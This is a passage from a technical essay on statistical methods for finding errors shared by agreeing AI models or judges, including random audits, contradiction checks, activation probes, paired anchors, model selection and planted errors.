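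Reviewing only the disputed items finds 400 errors and reveals nothing about the 270 errors among the agreed items. If the developer moves 100 of the reviews to randomly chosen agreed items, the other 900 still find about 360 errors, and those 100 find about three. The developer finds about 40 fewer errors among the disputed items but can then estimate the error rate among the agreed items.

Three errors in 100 checks give an estimated error rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6% to 8.5%. At those rates, the 9,000 agreed items contain between 56 and 767 errors, so disagreement selected between 34% and 88% of all the errors. The range is wide, but without the audit it would have been 4% to 100%. A developer who regularly handles similar batches can narrow it by pooling the results. Twelve errors in 400 checks, for example, would put the error rate among agreed items between 1.6%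 and 5.2%.

An audit may also find no errors at all. If the true rate is r, the chance of this in n checks is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for r gives

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so 100 clean checks rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence. In the example, they would still leave room for about 270 errors.

Nothing can replace checks of the agreed items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove this for any rule that selects items for review. A reviewer who sees only the selected items would get the same data if every unselected item were faulty, so no valid method can rule that out. They also prove that the number of checks needed to show that fewer than m faults remain among N unselected items is proportional to N/m, even if someone also labels every selected item. By the rule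 above, showing that fewer than 90 errors remain among the 9,000 takes about 300 checks that find no errors. The guarantee holds only if the developer settles on the selection rule before looking at the audit. If the developer changes the rule in response to the audit, the new rule needs a fresh sample.

Lawyers have used such audits for years, because computer-assisted searches leave most of a company's documents unread. They call the share of unread documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, and the field developed "an odd fixation" on that number. Webber's *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) warned that a small sample may contain no relevant documents and so wrongly suggest that the search found everything.

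Some recent audits of language models are open to the same objection. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts reviewed the 40 items on which a model was least confident and confirmed 35. They also confirmed all 24 items in a random sample of the rest, and the paper concludes that the labels are about as accurate as fully manual ones. But finding no errors in 24 items rules out only error rates above about 12%, and the rate among the 40 least confident items was 12.5%.

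Ding and Wu (2026) ran a more informative audit in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*. CyberGym is a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known software vulnerabilities. A language model checked each of its 1,507 tasks twice for inconsistent materials, such as a description of the wrong bug. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the rest. Two people then independently reviewed 90 of the agreed tasks without seeing the model's verdicts. They found no mistakes in 40 tasks that both rounds had passed, which puts an upper limit of about 7.5% on the error rate among all 1,134 such tasks, or about 85 tasks.

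Of 25 tasks in which both rounds reported that the repaired program still contained a matching bug, two had been reported wrongly, so selection by disagreement had missed real errors. Reading those two tasks also showed why the reports were wrong. In one, the model had judged the repair from an incomplete patch, although the program already contained a later fix.

Auditors can also make mistakes, including the ones the models make. For *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026), two doctoral students judged 300 test inputs for computer programs. The cases set aside for a further decision included 25 where the students disagreed and 24 drawn in a 10% sample of the cases where they agreed and nothing else seemed wrong. The paper notes that two reviewers can misread a specification in the same way.

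### Contradiction checks

A random audit of 100 items finds only about three of the 270 hidden errors, and a person has to judge every item. Logic can expose some errors without anyone knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues use complement pairs, which are pairs of claims where exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72." A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

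The consistency floor is the share of pairs on which this happens:

consistency floor = pairs on which both models accept both claims / all pairs

Each pair contains exactly one false claim, so two models that both accept both claims must agree on a false one. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a lower bound on the rate of false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, and the developer can establish without any labels that it is at least 6%.

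In the other four pairs, the models accept the false claim and reject the true one. These answers are consistent, so without labels they look the same as correct ones. For example, the models can accept "61 is greater than 72" and reject "61 is less than 72" without contradicting themselves.

The floor works best on models that contradict themselves often. When Gorbett and colleagues used the models' own yes-or-no outputs, the floor accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a tendency to say yes to everything, and removing that tendency lowered the share to between 30% and 78%. For one type of probe trained on both claims of each pair, the share was only 5% on a set of reading questions. In that set, 73% of the false agreements were pairs that both probes had answered consistently and wrongly. Training a model to be consistent can therefore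 make its remaining errors harder to find.

The result can still be a useful warning. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the floor alone showed that at least 2% to 11% were. But the result depends on pairs in which exactly one claim is true. "The drug lowers blood pressure" and "The drug raises blood pressure" are both false if the drug has no effect. If both claims in a pair can be true, correct answers would be counted as errors.

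### Predicting which agreed answers are wrong

Gorbett and colleagues also trained a false-agreement detector, a classifier that uses the two models' internal activations to rank the claims both accept by how likely each claim is to be false. Its AUROC was 0.82 on the dataset it was trained on. In the top tenth of its ranking, 31% to 48% of claims were false, compared with 5% to 18% in a random selection.

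On datasets the detector had not seen, its AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.66, depending on the type of probe. For some pairs of models the ranking was worse than chance, with an AUROC as low as 0.11, so reviewers would have read the safest claims first. The detector therefore works best where developers already have labels and need it least.

The second model contributed little to this detector. A version trained on only the better model's activations did slightly better, and a probe trained just to recognise true claims reached 0.90. These results suggest that shared errors leave no distinctive pattern in the two models' combined activations, and that the best way to find them is to judge more accurately whether claims are true.

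Tan and colleagues got a somewhat different result for self-consistent errors. They had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's internal state, and combined that probe's score with the score from a probe on the first model. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to science questions, the probe on Qwen alone had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.88, but the Llama's probe alone scored 0.87, so most of the gain came from using a stronger model. Adding a Llama with only 3 billion parameters still raised the score to 0.85, though its own probe was slightly worse than Qwen's, so a different model can add some information without being better.

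A simpler ranking starts with the claims on which the less certain of the two probes was closest to its decision threshold, and it needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, 23% of the top tenth were false, compared with 10% of all jointly accepted claims. If the same ratio held in the budget example, 100 reviews of the top-ranked agreed items would find about seven errors instead of three. To estimate the hidden error rate from reviews chosen this way, the developer would have to give every agreed item a known chance of review and apply importance weights, because the sample would no longer be random.

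### External anchors

For numerical scores, Afrin and Shihab's proof that judges' scores cannot reveal a shared error means that a developer needs an external anchor. A single noisy anchor makes the shared error look larger than it is, and Afrin and Shihab remove this bias with a second one. Let the panel's average score be q + e, where q is the true quality and e is the panel's error. The anchors give q + η₁ and q + η₂. Subtracting each anchor from the panel's score leaves e − η₁ and e − η₂. If the three errors are uncorrelated, then

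covariance of (e − η₁) and (e − η₂) = variance of e

because the anchors' noise appears in only one difference each and drops out.

In the earlier panel of four judges with mostly shared errors, the average had an error variance of 0.925. Estimating this variance with one anchor whose noise variance is 0.3 would give 1.225. Two suitable anchors would give the correct value.

The method requires that each anchor's errors average zero and are unrelated to the errors of the panel and the other anchor. Two more language models used as anchors may well fail these conditions. If both overrate exactly the same answers as the panel, the shared error cancels from both differences, the estimate drops to 0.025, and the developer would conclude that the panel is almost perfect. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as an exact answer check and a separate judge.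 In their tests, two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they did not tend to prefer the same answers.

Afrin and Shihab also derive a certificate, a guaranteed limit on how far a search for high-scoring answers can exploit the panel's errors. They tested it on 80 mathematics problems with two answers each, using the answer key as one anchor and a reward model as the other. The estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for having only 80 pairs was about 0.61. In all 855 settings, the limit was no lower than the largest error the scoring scale allowed, so the certificate was valid but uninformative.

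The allowance shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so reaching 0.017 would take about 100,000 pairs. The limit from a clean random audit shrinks much faster, in proportion to the number of checks. In this test the answer key also gave the true quality of every answer, so the researchers could measure the panel's errors directly. The certificate would be more useful where both anchors are noisy, but its conditions are hardest to verify there.

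Even an automatic test can accept a wrong answer. In CyberGym, an agent passes a task if its input crashes the vulnerable version of a program but not the repaired one. Ding and Wu examined the 1,286 tasks that one model passed and concluded that in 89 of them (7%) the input had triggered a different bug from the intended one. In one task, the intended bug was in how a text-layout program reads substitution tables. The agent's input crashed another part of the program, and passed only because the repaired version also fixed that part. A language model made most of these judgements and nobody has validated them independently, so the 7% is provisional.

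### Choosing different models

Developers can also try to make the models' errors less alike, so that more errors show up as disagreements. Pretraining the models separately is the most expensive approach. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models with different pretraining seeds made somewhat better ensembles, but all the members still rewarded some of the same flaws. Using models from different families is cheap but reduces false agreement very little.

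Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, choose a panel of models by how much information its members provide together. If errors were independent, the best panel would be the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, the method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers add the most information about the truth to the answers of those already chosen. On yes-or-no versions of medical exam questions, the best five-model panel chosen this way was wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models.

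Simply penalising similar answers did worse. The second and third models chosen this way were right only 66% and 67% of the time, although much stronger models were available. Accurate models tend to agree, so penalising similarity partly penalises accuracy. Gorbett and colleagues found the same problem when they looked for pairs with the least correlated errors. On simple factual statements, the least correlated pair had a false-agreement rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair.

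The gain from careful selection is small, and it requires labels. Turkmen and colleagues used about 6,700 labelled items to estimate how the models' answers depend on one another. They also calculated how much an unlimited number of models could achieve if a Gaussian copula describes the errors. If each model is right with probability α and the underlying correlation is ρ, the error rate of even the best way of combining their answers cannot fall below

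Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α at 80% and ρ at 0.55, the average they measured on the medical questions, the minimum is about 13%. The true minimum may differ, since Chen found that a copula fitted to pairs of models can underestimate how often all of them fail.

A panel that votes well is also not necessarily the best one for finding errors. *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches* (2026) derives an identity for yes-or-no votes:

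error of the vote = average error of the members − D_good + D_bad

D_good is the average share of members who differ from the vote on items where the vote is right, counted over the whole dataset, and D_bad is the same share where the vote is wrong. For a given average error, a voting system should have as little D_bad as possible. But a reviewer needs some D_bad, because only split votes lead to review. When a panel of five votes wrongly on ten items, a reviewer who reads every split vote will find all ten errors if the votes are 3–2 and none if they are 5–0.

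### Training models to disagree

Another approach trains models to differ on unlabelled data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gives one network several output layers, or heads. All the heads learn to fit the labelled data, while a second training term pushes their predictions toward independence on unlabelled data from the target setting. A person then labels the target items on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that predicts those labels best.

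For example, suppose the abusive comments in a forum's labelled data happen to be exactly the ones that contain a swear word. One head might learn to detect swearing and another to detect insults, and both would fit the data. They would differ on friendly swearing and polite insults, and labelling a few such comments would show which head is right. Ordinary training might have produced several heads that all detect swearing, and their agreement would have hidden the error they share.

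Newer work uses the same idea to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains heads for satellite and aerial images to agree on clear, labelled images and disagree on blurred ones, so that disagreement indicates an image is unlike the training data. The method doesn't show which head is right, and it doesn't help with a familiar-looking image that every head has learned to label wrongly.

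*Dual Consensus* (2026) applies forced disagreement to training on majority votes. A copy of the model first unlearns its most common answer to a question. The method then scores each answer by the harmonic mean of its shares in the original model's samples and the copy's:

score = 2 p₀ p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

Suppose the original model gives the wrong answer, 18, in 60% of its samples and the right answer, 24, in 30%. After unlearning, the copy gives 18 in 5% and 24 in 50%. The scores are 0.09 for 18 and 0.38 for 24, so the method chooses 24. The paper's proof that the method beats a majority vote assumes that the most common answer is wrong and that the right one survives unlearning. If the most common answer were right and unlearning suppressed it just as strongly, the method would choose the wrong answer.

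Forced disagreement is informative when more than one rule fits the labelled data, training leads at least one model towards the right rule, and an outside label can settle the dispute. Otherwise it may be noise. In the budget example, a new model that contradicted the others on a random tenth of the agreed items would create 900 disputes containing about 27 errors, the same 3% a reviewer would find by choosing agreed items at random. If the 900 disputes contained 135 errors, or 15%, they would be helping reviewers find errors they had been missing. Labelling a random sample of the new disputes would show which case applies.

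### Planted errors

A developer can also insert items with known errors and count how many the system selects for review. Planted errors are useful when real ones are rare. If 3% of agreed items contain errors, an auditor reads about 33 of them for each error found, while every planted item tests whether the system catches an error. Planted items can also show whether human reviewers are still paying attention.

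Suppose the developer in the budget example plants 200 errors and the models disagree about 150 of them. Recall on the planted errors is 75%, with a 95% interval of about 68% to 81%. If real errors were equally easy to catch, the 400 found among the disputed items would imply a total of 533, with 133 hidden. In fact 270 are hidden, so recall on real errors is 60%. This falls outside the interval because the interval allows for chance in the sample but not for a difference between planted and real errors.

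People can plant only the kinds of error they think of. In Gun's study of company reports, all four models missed some loan limits because the keyword rules that selected their input had left out the relevant text. Planting limits only in the selected passages would not have revealed this. Asking a language model to write the errors creates a similar problem, because a model that treats a false claim as true is unlikely to plant it as an error.

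Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari formalize this kind of test. An auditor takes items that the system ought to select, creates variants by a declared procedure, and measures how many escape selection. The test guarantees a limit on the escape rate, but only for variants produced by that procedure.

### Costs and guarantees

A random audit is the only one of these methods that puts an upper limit on the number of hidden errors without assuming anything about how the models err, as long as the auditors are right. It can also test the other methods, for example by showing whether a more varied panel has lowered the error rate among items the models agree on.

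| Method | Main cost | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Human checks, mostly of correct items | An upper limit on the hidden error rate, about 3/n after n clean checks | Most individual errors, and any that the auditors also make |
| Contradiction check | Extra model runs and a valid opposite for each claim | A minimum rate of shared error | Consistent wrong answers |
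| False-agreement detector | Labels from similar data and access to the models' activations | A ranking of agreed items, with no guarantee | Errors unlike those it learned from |
| Two anchors | Two outside measures with unrelated errors, and many samples | An estimate of the error in a panel's average score | Errors that the anchors share with the panel |
| More varied models | Extra training, or labels for choosing members | More disputes to review, with no guarantee that they contain errors | Errors that every member still makes |
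| Planted errors | Writing realistic errors | Recall for the planted kinds of error | Kinds that nobody planted |
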